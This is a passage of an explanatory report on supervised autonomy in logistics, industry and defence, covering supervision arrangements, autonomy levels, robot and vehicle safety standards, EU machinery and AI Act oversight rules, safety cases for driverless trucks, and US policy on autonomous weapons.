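# Supervised autonomy in logistics, defence and industry: how it is deployed and when human supervision is reduced

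## What supervised autonomy is and the ways its scope can grow

In supervised autonomy, a machine performs a task by itself while a person monitors it, approves some of its steps or can intervene. Warehouses, freight companies, factories, mines, process plants and armed forces all run machines this way, though the person's share of the work varies widely among them.

In a warehouse, a robotic arm picks items out of a bin and drops them into boxes. Most of the time nobody watches it. When its software can't find a promising grip, such as on a transparent bag or two items stuck together, the arm stops and sends a camera image to a remote worker. The worker marks a spot to grip, and the arm carries on. While it waits for an answer, the warehouse loses only that arm's output.

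A freight truck leaves less time for a person to respond. *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Aurora Innovation, an American developer of self-driving trucks, launched a fleet with nobody in the front seats. Firms in this business employ remote assistants, who help when a truck sends a request but neither watch it continuously nor drive it. *Bot Auto to use U.S.-based remote assistants for its autonomous trucking operations* (Guthrie, 2026) describes this arrangement at another company. At 65 miles an hour a truck covers about 29 metres every second, so it would travel about 145 metres while an assistant spent five seconds making sense of a video feed. The software therefore has to brake and steer around obstacles in the lane without human help.

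A warship's defensive gun, such as the US Navy's Phalanx, tracks incoming missiles by radar and, in automatic mode, fires without a further order unless a sailor at a console stops it. A missile flying at 300 metres a second crosses three kilometres in ten seconds, so the sailor would have about that long to recognise that the radar has picked up a friendly aircraft instead and stop the gun.

### What the person has to do

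Four supervision arrangements cover most of what companies and armed forces do. Many machines run under more than one of them.

| Arrangement | The person must notice | The person must decide | The person must do | Time | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action (human in the loop) | A fault in what the machine proposes | Whether to permit this action | Confirm or refuse | As long as the task can wait | The machine does not act |
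| Continuous watching with a veto (human on the loop) | Trouble, usually without a prompt | Whether to stop or override the machine | Halt it or take over before harm occurs | Often seconds | The machine acts |
| Help on request (remote assistance) | The request, and enough of the scene to understand it | What the machine should do next | Send advice or pick an option | Seconds to minutes, while the machine waits | The machine keeps waiting or goes to a safe state |
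| Review afterwards | Errors and patterns in the logs | Whether the machine's permissions or software should change | Restrict, correct or withdraw it | Hours to weeks | The machine continues as before |

The last column deserves the most attention because the usual names do not determine its entries. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) compares several maritime schemes, two of which use the word "delegated" for opposite defaults. In the UK Marine Industries Alliance's code of practice, a vessel under "delegated" control announces what it intends to do and then acts unless the operator objects within a certain time. Bureau Veritas, a certification company, uses "human delegated" for a ship whose decisions a human must confirm, so an operator who fails to respond prevents the ship from acting. The American Bureau of Shipping even applies "human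 in the loop" to systems that act unless a human vetoes the action in time and to systems that act first and report afterward, although neither kind needs anyone's approval.

Help on request has its own weakness because the machine, rather than a person, has to detect when help is needed. If a truck's software misreads a scene without detecting any uncertainty, it sends no request, and even a skilled human assistant won't know there is a problem to look at.

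People can also exercise control before the machine starts. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, describes three policies that Amoroso and Tamburrini proposed for autonomous weapons. Under "denied autonomy", a human controls every critical event, which is close to approving each action. Under "supervised autonomy", in their narrower sense, humans watch the weapon at all times and intervene when necessary. "Boxed autonomy" confines the weapon to an operational box set by a human. The person who sets the box supervises in advance, so their control depends largely on whether conditions inside it stay as they expected.

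### Levels of automation, and the trouble with one label

The practice of ranking machines by how much they do alone goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). At an MIT laboratory, they worked on remotely operated underwater vehicles with mechanical arms and studied how an operator might supervise a partly autonomous machine instead of guiding its every movement.

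A ten-level scale bears their name, and the American Bureau of Shipping adapted it for ships. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 a narrowed set, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it allows the human a limited time to veto before it acts. From level 7 up it acts without consulting the human. At level 7 it always informs the human afterwards, at level 8 only when the human asks, and at level 9 only when its own program calls for it. At level 10 it ignores the human altogether.

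The ladder describes choosing and acting quite well, but it barely covers who gathers and interprets the information. A person who approves a proposal based on a badly filtered display has little control. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split the work into four functions, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. For the picking arm, all four are automatic on an easy item. On a hard one, the remote worker makes the decision and the other three functions stay automatic.

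Bureau Veritas based its scheme for ships on the same four functions. The system performs all four in both degree A3 and degree A4, and the only difference is that it tells the human about every decision under A3 but only about emergencies under A4. That difference is large for anyone who has to step in, but it doesn't show up in a scheme that records only who performs each function.

Splitting a machine's work into functions also makes a single autonomy label for the whole machine harder to justify. For *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense from outside the department, reviewed many studies of "levels of autonomy" and judged such levels counter-productive. The task force argued that they draw attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the operator, and wrongly imply that a vehicle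 can work at one fixed level for an entire mission. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) quotes the board's alternative, in which autonomy belongs to a particular action of a system, within specified boundaries. In shipping, the International Maritime Organization similarly accepts that a ship may operate at several degrees of autonomy in one voyage, and the UK code allows different levels for different functions on the same vessel.

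The same level number can also mean different things in different fields, so a buyer can't tell from the number alone what staffing a system needs. On the scale for cars, as Calvert describes it, a level 4 vehicle has full operational control, with at most a human monitoring it from a distance. On the scale for surgical robots, a level 4 robot performs a whole procedure under human supervision.

Labels still have a use, since a regulator has to group similar cases somehow. The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025), from the US aviation regulator, keeps four categories but attaches them to tasks and not to aircraft:

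- **Assistive** automation helps the pilot, who performs the task.
- **Supervised** automation performs the task while the pilot monitors it, and the pilot must be able to take over.
- **Alternative** automation needs no monitoring while it runs, but it may not work in all conditions, and the pilot performs the task in the rest.
- **Autonomous** automation runs without monitoring and leaves the pilot no means of performing the task.

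The last category is the most demanding because nobody can step in, so the automation must respond properly to every condition it could meet. If we apply the scheme to a truck with an empty cab and remote staff who can only advise, steering belongs in that category. But even in a truck described as driverless, the inspection before departure may still be entirely manual, and a remote assistant may choose the way round a closed road.

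### Four terms for describing an operation

The *operating domain* is the set of places, conditions, tasks and speeds in which a system is approved to work by itself. A truck's operating domain might be one interstate highway, in daylight, up to a certain speed, in dry weather or light rain. Even a "fully autonomous" system is limited to a mission "within a defined scope", according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology definition that the National Academies reprint.

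The *safe fallback* is the state a system puts itself in when it cannot continue. A truck pulls onto the shoulder and stops, while a picking arm stops moving. The Defense Science Board listed automatic return to base after a loss of communications among the proven abilities of military drones that the services used too little. A good fallback lets the assistant take as long as needed to think about a stationary truck. The ship's gun has no such fallback during an attack, because the missile keeps coming if the gun ceases fire. The sailor therefore has only seconds to respond, while the warehouse worker has a minute.

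The *intervention rate* is how often a person takes over, corrects or helps the machine, per hour, mile or task. The rate falls when the machine improves, but also when the routes get easier, when supervisors miss errors they used to catch, or when the company changes what it counts. Outsiders often cannot check which has happened. In February 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to seven developers of autonomous vehicles, including Aurora, and all seven refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in.

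The *supervision ratio* is the number of machines that one person supervises at once. Waymo, which runs robotaxis, has about 70 assistants on duty at any moment for some 3,000 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That is roughly 43 cars per person. The assistants give advice and do not control the cars directly, so this figure is not comparable with a ratio for people who watch continuously.

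Simple arithmetic ties the ratio to the intervention rate. If one person supports *N* machines, each machine sends *r* requests an hour and each request takes *t* hours to handle, the share of the person's time that goes on requests is

$$N \times r \times t$$

The share of an assistant's time spent on requests has to stay well below 1, because requests arrive in bunches. If all of Waymo's cars were driving at once and each request took two minutes, an assistant could handle at most 30 requests an hour, or about 0.7 per car per hour. A ratio of 43 cars per assistant is feasible only if the cars need help less often than that.

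### The usual rollout

Developers tend to introduce such a system in stages. They begin in simulation, where a crash does no damage but the results are only as good as the simulated world. Next, the software runs silently while a human does the work, and developers compare its choices with the person's. This is an easy way to find disagreements, but it cannot show how they would have ended, because the software's choices are never carried out. The machine then operates under its own control with a supervisor present, such as a safety driver, who can take over at once. After that, the supervisor moves to a remote desk, and finally the company adds machines.

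Each step removes a layer of protection that the previous step relied on, and developers commonly write a *safety case* for the riskier steps. This is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use and operating domain. Lockridge reports that Aurora completed one before it launched its July 2026 trucks and had already used the same framework for night driving and new routes.

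Real rollouts are less orderly than the list. Aurora started commercial driverless runs in Texas in spring 2025. The truck maker Paccar then asked for an observer in the driver's seat, and Aurora put a person back in the cab. Jacobs reports in *Driverless freight hits a new milestone with Aurora's 1,000-mile route* that months later, 10 of the company's 30 trucks ran fully driverless and many of its vehicles still carried an observer. Aurora's routes kept getting longer over the same period.

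### Four ways in which scope grows

"More autonomy" can mean at least four different changes, and each needs its own evidence. An imaginary truck, for example, carries paper towels between Dallas and Houston by day. One assistant serves ten such trucks and must approve any detour before a truck takes it.

The company can widen the *operating domain*, for example by adding night driving, while the cargo, the desk and the rule on detours stay the same. Aurora's software releases mostly did this. Aurora began with daytime runs between Dallas and Houston, then added night driving and the road west to El Paso, and later a 1,000-mile route from Fort Worth to Phoenix.

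It can give the machine *more consequential actions*, meaning those whose failure does more harm or irreversible harm. If the truck carries petrol instead of paper towels, it still drives the same road at the same hours, supervised by the same desk, but a crash that would have closed a lane could now start a fire. For the ship's gun, the equivalent is permission to fire at crewed aircraft as well as missiles.

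An organisation can assign *more machines to each supervisor*, such as twenty trucks instead of ten, without changing the trucks themselves. Aurora expected to grow from 30 trucks to more than 200 by the end of 2026, but that growth would increase the number of trucks per supervisor only if the number of supervisors grew more slowly than the fleet.

It can also make human involvement *later or rarer*. The truck might announce a detour and take it unless the assistant objects within thirty seconds, or take it and report afterwards. The route, cargo and ratio stay the same, but the assistant, who used to approve detours, can only veto them in the first case and read a log of them in the second.

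Aurora's empty cab is hard to classify because accounts of the observer's role differ. FreightWaves' *Aurora races toward scale with new driverless hardware* describes the observer as a safeguard and quotes a Morgan Stanley analyst who called the empty cab "the final significant milestone" before commercial use. Aurora says the observer only monitored the trip and helped with breakdowns, did not interact with the truck in driverless mode, and could have sat in any seat. Some of the new trucks still carry an employee in the back for roadside help. If Aurora is right, removing the observer changed none of the four things above. At the time, Paccar and Volvo had not fully approved runs without an observer, so at least two manufacturers did not yet consider the observer a formality.

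The four changes are defined separately, but their effects interact. Suppose that each of the imaginary trucks sends one request every two hours and that a request takes the assistant four minutes. Ten trucks then require 20 minutes of work per hour. If night driving doubles the requests per truck, the work rises to a manageable 40 minutes. Doubling the number of trucks while keeping them on day shifts has the same effect. Making both changes requires 80 minutes of work per hour, which is impossible for one assistant, although either change alone is manageable.

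## What civil standards and law ask for

An assistant who gets 80 minutes of requests every hour will keep some machines waiting, and those machines have to stay safe in the meantime. Civil safety standards for robots and driverless vehicles likewise rely on sensors, brakes and guards to protect people nearby, whether or not anybody is watching. Requirements for the supervisor appear mainly in European law and in truck developers' safety arguments, and they are much vaguer than the requirements for brakes.

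### Standards for robots and driverless vehicles

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robot arms, has two parts. The International Organization for Standardization issued new editions of both in 2025. Part 1 is for the robot's manufacturer, and Part 2 is for the integrator, the firm that adds a gripper, places the arm in a work area and connects it to other machines. Both parts are necessary because a light, slow arm may be harmless when holding a paper cup but dangerous when holding a blade. For the same reason, the 2025 edition replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application".

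An integrator has two main ways to let people share a space with the arm. With speed and separation monitoring, sensors measure the distance to the nearest person, and the arm slows or stops before it can touch anyone. With power and force limiting, the arm may touch a person but cannot press hard enough to injure them. The force limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification that ISO merged into the new edition. For a sustained press, the specification allows 140 newtons on the chest and 65 on the face. If measurements on the finished cell stay under the limits, people can work next to the arm without an attendant.

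ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, which carry pallets and other loads around warehouses and factories. These trucks must detect people in their path and stop before hitting them. Testers check this with a cylinder 200 millimetres in diameter lying on the floor, roughly the size of a fallen person's body, and an upright cylinder 70 millimetres in diameter, roughly the size of a leg. The standard also requires half a metre of clearance for people beside the truck's path. Where racking or a wall makes that impossible, the site must treat the area as a hazard zone with stricter conditions, such as a lower speed.

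The American standard for industrial mobile robots, ANSI/RIA R15.08, also covers machines that combine a vehicle with an arm. Its committee published the part for manufacturers in 2020 and the part for integrators in 2023. The standard defines three types of robot. Type A is a mobile base alone, type B adds an attachment such as a conveyor, and type C carries an arm. Type C is the hardest to assess because the arm can reach beyond the area the base's scanners protect.

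Legged robots are an exception to the assumption behind most of these rules that cutting the power makes a machine safe. A wheeled truck stands still when it loses power, but a two-legged robot falls over, and one 1.7 metres tall can hit anyone within about that distance. ISO 25785-1, still a draft, covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. Until ISO publishes it, a factory that wants to use a humanoid outside a fenced cell has no dedicated standard to follow and must work out for itself how to stop the robot safely.

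### One risk assessment, step by step

Two further standards supply the method. ISO 12100 sets out the order of the steps, and ISO 13849-1 gives a way to decide how reliable a protective function must be. As an example, an imaginary driverless pallet truck weighs 1,500 kilograms with its load and travels at 1.5 metres a second along an aisle that workers cross on foot.

The assessor first identifies the hazard, in this case that the truck could crush a worker against the racking. ISO 13849-1 has two grades of severity, one for injuries that heal and one for injuries that are permanent or fatal. This hazard gets the higher grade. Exposure also has two grades, and it is high here because workers cross the aisle many times a shift. The assessor then judges whether a worker could get out of the way. A worker usually could if the truck is moving at 1.5 metres a second and there is half a metre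 of space to step into. A decision tree turns these answers into a required performance level, from *a* (the least reliable) to *e* (the most). The result here is *d*, but it would be *e* if the racking left no room to step aside.

Under ISO 12100, the designer first tries to remove the hazard, for example by sending the workers down another aisle or making the truck slower. Guards and sensors come next. Warning lights and floor markings come last, because they work only if people notice them. Suppose that the aisle has to stay shared, so the designer chooses a laser scanner that triggers the brakes. The scanner has to see at least as far as the truck needs to stop. With speed *v*, reaction time *t* and braking deceleration *a*, that distance is

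$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 1.5 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the truck needs about 1.6 metres to stop for a person standing still. At 2 metres per second it needs 2.6 metres. A site manager who raises the speed by a third to move more pallets therefore needs a protective field about 65% longer and has to redo this part of the assessment.

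Level *d* means that the scanner, its controller and the brakes together fail dangerously less than once in a million hours of operation. Fifty trucks that each run 6,000 hours a year total 300,000 hours, so at the worst permitted rate the fleet would have one such failure about every three years. The failure would injure someone only if a person were in the truck's way.

That figure covers equipment that breaks, but not working equipment that fails to detect someone, such as a scanner whose beam passes above a worker's outstretched arm or a camera system that has never learned to recognise a person carrying a large box. Developers of road vehicles use a separate standard for each problem. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes how the company uses ISO 26262 for failures and ISO 21448 for situations that exceed what a working system can handle. In one of its examples of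 the latter, Aurora kept its trucks off the road when there was ice because it had not designed them for icy roads.

The assessor gets no credit for a supervisor in the pallet truck's calculation, so if the company removed someone who had been watching the aisle on a screen, the required level would still be *d*. For this hazard, the standards make it fairly easy to operate without an attendant, provided that the automatic protection is good enough.

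### The supervisor in the EU Machinery Regulation

In the United States, companies mostly follow these standards voluntarily, though regulators can cite them against an employer who ignores a known hazard. The EU has a binding law, EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive with no transition period, according to Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026). Manufacturers wanted more time to meet its cybersecurity provisions, and in January 2026 several industry associations signed CEMA's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026).

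The regulation defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery with a mode in which it ensures all its essential safety functions, within its travel and working area, "without permanent interaction of an operator". Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function, meaning a device through which a person at a distance receives information and alerts and gives limited orders. The person need not watch all the time. Annex III sets these conditions:

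- The supervisor may order the machine to stop, to start, or to move to a safe position and a safe state. The function must allow no other action.
- The orders may work only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are operational.
- The information must give a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning.
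- The machine must alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that require intervention.
- The machine must be unable to operate when the supervisory function is not active.

The control system must also perform its safety functions by itself, even while it carries out a supervisor's order. The machine must either work in a zone enclosed by guards or protective devices, or detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby. Depending on the risk assessment, it may have to do both. So if a supervisor orders the pallet truck to start while a worker is standing in front of it, the truck should not move.

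The permitted orders are narrower than what remote staff often do. If a pallet blocks the aisle, the supervisor can stop the truck or send it to a safe position, but drawing a new route around the pallet is not among the permitted orders. A manufacturer who wants to offer rerouting would presumably have to treat it as remote control. A remote-controlled machine must stop automatically in cases such as the driver losing control or no validation signal arriving within a specified time.

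Read literally, the second condition might make the supervisor's stop order ineffective when it would be most useful, because the protective devices are no longer operational if a scanner fails. The control system must probably have stopped the truck by itself already, but a designer would still want to settle this with an assessor before building the interface.

None of the conditions limits how many machines one person supervises or sets a time limit for that person's response. A screen can show a complete view of each of forty trucks even when the supervisor is looking at only one. The regulation covers machine design, so a manufacturer can comply without knowing how many trucks the warehouse will assign to each supervisor.

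The same limitation affects later changes. A "substantial modification" is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that requires certain new protective measures, such as guards that require changes to the safety control system. Taking the truck into an outdoor yard could well meet that definition, but doubling the number of trucks per supervisor probably doesn't, because it changes nothing in the machine. The manufacturer's instructions must describe the intended travel area, working area and danger zones, but the regulation has no similar requirement for staffing. Member states may add rules to protect workers who use machinery, as long as those rules don't force changes to the machine that conflict with the regulation.

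The regulation does not cover much of what the other sections discuss. It excludes weapons, machinery made specially for the military or police, seagoing vessels, aircraft (delivery drones come under aviation rules) and motor vehicles that fall under the EU's road-vehicle approval system. A driverless haul truck that never leaves a quarry would normally count as machinery, though mining codes add further duties.

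According to the law firm Gowling WLG, a notified body (an organisation that a government designates to assess products) must check safety components and embedded systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. The firm concludes that any use of machine learning for a safety function will require certification, but this may overstate the requirement. A vision system that keeps learning in the warehouse is clearly self-evolving, but it is less clear whether the phrase covers systems whose software the manufacturer freezes before sale, which include many person-detection systems.

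### Article 14 of the AI Act after the Omnibus

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act contains the more ambitious requirement for human oversight. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice anomalies;
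- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

Article 14 lets an overseer override any output, which goes well beyond the Machinery Regulation's three orders to stop, start and park a truck. But it contains no test of whether the oversight works. A provider can warn supervisors about automation bias in a training module, and they may still approve nearly everything. The article sets a minimum number of people only for remote biometric identification, where at least two must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

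In July 2026 the EU changed both the timetable and the place of machinery in it. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amending law, which entered into force on 27 July. Its amendments skip from Article 11 of the AI Act to Article 17, so the wording of Article 14 stays as it was. The dates are different:

| Category | Original date for high-risk duties | Date after the Omnibus |
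|---|---|---|
| Uses that Annex III of the AI Act lists, such as AI safety components in the supply of water, gas or electricity | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under the EU product laws in Annex I, such as lifts and pressure equipment | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | 2 August 2027, directly under the AI Act | By 2 August 2028, through new requirements in the Machinery Regulation |

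Machinery used to be in Section A of Annex I of the AI Act, where the high-risk requirements apply directly. The Omnibus moved it to Section B, where only a few of the Act's articles apply, and Article 14 is not one of them. Motor vehicles and civil aircraft were in Section B from the start. Article 14 therefore does not directly govern the pallet truck, the robot arm or the freight truck, though it can directly govern an AI safety component in a gas network.

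The European Commission must now add AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. These must reflect the AI Act's main technical requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. They do not have to reflect Article 26, which requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A future machinery rule may therefore require a good stop button and a clear display but set few requirements for the people who use them, unless the Commission adds such requirements or national workplace law covers them.

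Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, from a French body that works on occupational risks, describes the practical advantage for manufacturers, who in principle no longer need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* takes the opposing view. It describes a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker and leaves no record of why, and it objects mainly that manufacturers have no equivalent AI-specific regime until the delegated act arrives.

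The complaint is partly right. The Machinery Regulation does not yet have rules to match the AI Act's on training data, for instance. But besides the outside assessment, it does require machinery with self-evolving behaviour to stay within defined limits, and its Annex III has a provision on recording data about safety-related decisions, which is relevant to the missing record in the forklift example. The Omnibus also addresses one of Social Europe's worries, that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude AI-supported braking. An AI system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, but not if it is used solely for automation or convenience.

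During the gap, manufacturers may rely on standards. High-risk AI in machinery that complies with harmonised standards under the AI Act (standards the EU has formally recognised) will be presumed to conform to the corresponding machinery requirements. Those standards have been slow to appear, which was one reason for the Omnibus. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised ones exist, and to take account of the state of science and technology to avoid liability.

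### Safety cases: claim, argument and evidence

A driverless truck on a public highway can't stop whenever something enters a scanner field, and no engineer can list every situation it will meet. Developers therefore tend to supplement fixed requirements with a safety case, which consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that could be false, such as "the truck detects a blocked camera within one second". Evidence includes test results, analyses and audits. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, including any assumptions. People most easily leave out the argument, but without an explanation of why the results also apply in the wet, a thousand successful tests on a dry track provide little support for a claim about rain.

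UL 4600, a standard from the American organisation UL, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should contain. UL first published it in 2020, and the 2023 edition added material on heavy trucks. The standard lists many topics and known pitfalls that the developer must address or justify leaving out, but it doesn't prescribe a particular sensor, test distance or crash rate. It also requires an assessment by people independent of the development team, and it requires the company to track safety indicators once the product is in service.

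Aurora has published the upper part of its own framework. Its top claim is that its self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it. The first two are that the vehicle is acceptably safe in normal operation (G1, "proficient") and when faults and failures occur (G2, "fail-safe"). The third is that the company evaluates and resolves the safety issues it identifies (G3, "continuously improving"). The last two are that the vehicle is acceptably safe in case of foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events (G4, "resilient") and that the enterprise is trustworthy (G5). In its slides, Aurora (2024) counts 239 claims under "proficient" and 45 under "fail-safe".

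The framework is a template. According to Aurora's *Welcome to Safety Case 101*, the company will have a separate safety case for each combination of use, vehicle type and operating domain. In Aurora's safety report, the case for a vehicle with an operator in the cab includes claims about hiring, training and procedures, and about whether the operator can control the vehicle. Without an operator, these claims become irrelevant and the case has to rely on other claims instead.

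### One branch, written out

Aurora's G2 claim is that the vehicle is acceptably safe "in presence of faults and failures". Suppose the claim under it is that *when a failure prevents the truck from continuing, it reaches a safe fallback with nobody aboard*. The wording of this claim and of the table is illustrative, not Aurora's. The argument is that the truck must complete four steps, none of which depends on a prompt answer from a remote assistant.

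| Claim | Evidence | Event that reopens the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The truck detects the failure in time | Engineers block lenses, unplug sensors and cut power to a computer, on a track and in simulation, and time the response | Remote staff notice a fault before the truck does |
| It keeps enough sensing, steering, braking and power to stop | Engineers analyse which parts the main and backup systems share, then drive on the track with each main unit disabled | One fault disables both systems |
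| It chooses an acceptable place to stop | Surveyors record shoulders and exits along the route, and engineers simulate failures on bridges and in roadworks | Trucks stop in a traffic lane more often than the case assumed |
| It stays safe after it has stopped | Engineers test the warning lights, and roadside crews run timed drills | Another vehicle nearly hits a stationary truck |

Aurora's report describes behaviour that fits the first three rows. If dirt covers a sensor, the truck detects the loss of quality and tries to clean the lens with air and washer fluid. If that fails, it pulls over. In poor visibility it slows down or heads for an exit or the shoulder, and also requests feedback from a remote assistant. The fourth row has a legal side too, since nobody aboard can set out warning triangles, and a US exemption allows warning beacons instead.

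The second row is harder to meet than it looks, because "enough braking and steering" means enough for a minute or two, and the tests have to last that long. From 65 miles an hour, a truck that brakes gently at 2 metres per second squared takes about 15 seconds and 210 metres to stop. If it has to drive another mile at 45 miles an hour to find a shoulder, its backup systems must work for a further 80 seconds.

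Shared parts can also make a double failure much more likely than it would be if the units failed independently. If each of two brake controllers fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. But if 5% of failures affect both controllers at once, perhaps because they share a power supply, a double failure happens about once in 200,000 hours, or 500 times as often. The tests with one unit disabled would give the same results in either case, so only the analysis of shared parts would reveal the difference.

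A company has to update its safety case when the assumptions behind it change. New software, another truck model, a longer route or a different remote staffing plan can each undermine a claim, so the company has to check which claims are affected. Events on the road can also require it to review the case. Aurora's safety case includes the claim "G3.1 Safety performance indicators are measured, analyzed, and used to monitor safety". Under UL 4600, such an indicator links a measurement and a threshold to a particular claim. If the case claims that the trucks stop in a traffic lane at most once per 100,000 miles and they stop three times, the claim is false even if no truck has crashed.

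### The objection from the Nimrod crash

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made the main objection to this method in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People who write a safety case start from the conclusion that the system is safe, then look for evidence that supports it. They tend to find what they are looking for and discount the rest, especially when a launch date depends on the result. Leveson wanted analysts to try to show that the system is *unsafe*, as traditional hazard analysis does.

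She drew on the loss of an RAF Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people aboard died. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft for the Ministry of Defence a few years earlier. *The Nimrod Review*, published in 2009 by Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This assumption had turned preparing the safety case into a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems had left more than 40% of the hazards open when it declared the task finished.

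Some of Aurora's evidence is open to the same suspicion. The company recreated fatal crashes from 2018 to 2022 involving human-driven heavy trucks on its Dallas–Houston route. In 29 of them, its system could have been driving the truck that started the collision, and Aurora concluded that the system would have prevented all 29. The result is relevant because drivers do make those mistakes, but the set of cases favours Aurora because every crash began with a human error, and self-driving software may make errors that no human would. Aurora's *Guiding the Industry* calls the company's safety case work "proven" because it has closed cases for several product releases, but closing a case shows only that Aurora has accepted its own argument, which is weaker than proof.

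Aurora's engineers also look for dangerous scenarios that nobody has thought of, using brainstorming, simulation and track tests, and then change the design or restrict where the truck may drive. This is close to what Leveson recommends. A company can include the results in a safety case, so the objection applies more to how people write safety cases than to the format itself.

Defenders of safety cases reply that an independent reviewer can correct the authors' bias. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, the defence technology company QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that it had endorsed the work without checking it properly. Besides independence, a reviewer needs the time to read the evidence, the expertise to construct counterexamples and the authority to delay a launch.

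Indicators tracked in service are a better answer, since the people who write the safety case don't choose what happens on the road. But they do choose what to count and where to set the threshold, and outsiders may never see the results, just as Senator Markey could not obtain intervention rates. Indicators also provide little evidence about very rare events until a fleet has driven a great many miles.

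### Which documents set a threshold

None of these documents gives a numerical threshold at which a company may reduce supervision. Several contain precise figures, but these apply to machine parts, distances and forces.

| Document | Figures that it sets | What the company decides about supervision |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 (2025) | Limits on force, pressure and speed; reliability of safety functions | Whether anyone watches the cell |
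| ISO 3691-4 | Clearances; reliability of person detection and other safety functions | How many vehicles one person supervises |
| ANSI/RIA R15.08 | Reliability of safety functions | How many robots one person supervises |
| ISO 25785-1 | None in force, as it is a draft | How to supervise legged robots at all |
| EU Machinery Regulation | None for supervision | Number of machines per supervisor and response time |
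| AI Act, Article 14 | Two people to confirm a biometric match | How much oversight suits the risk |
| UL 4600 | None for acceptable risk | The indicators, their thresholds and the acceptable level of risk |
| Aurora's framework | None in its five main claims | When the evidence is sufficient to remove the operator |

Two warehouses could therefore buy the same certified trucks, with one assigning ten to each supervisor and the other forty, and both could comply with the standards. Any evidence that forty is safe would come from the second warehouse's own records, such as how long alerts wait for an answer on the busiest shift. The standards would not require it to set a limit on that wait before assigning forty trucks to each supervisor.

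## What military policy asks for

The main US policy on autonomous weapons requires specified officials to approve certain weapons before the armed forces develop and field them, and it lists what those officials must check. It sets no numerical requirements for the machine or its supervisor. Civil standards set them for the machine but leave requirements for the supervisor largely to the company.

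The US Department of Defense sets its policy in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect in January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. The directive covers weapons that apply force, lethal or not, but excludes mines, cyber capabilities and unarmed vehicles. It therefore doesn't cover a supply truck that drives itself to the front, even though the truck could injure someone.

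### Who selects the target

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, though it may find, track and rank candidates, choose the moment to fire and steer itself on the final approach. An *autonomous* weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon does the same, but its design lets an operator end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

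The Phalanx gun in automatic mode is therefore an autonomous weapon, even while a sailor watches it from a console. It would be semi-autonomous if it had to wait for the sailor's order before each engagement.

Semi-autonomous is a looser category than human in the loop, because the operator may select a "specific target group" instead of a single target. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a model of tank does not. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a case in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The directive doesn't make clear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank covers 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the search could cover about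 300 square kilometres and include tanks that the operator never selected.

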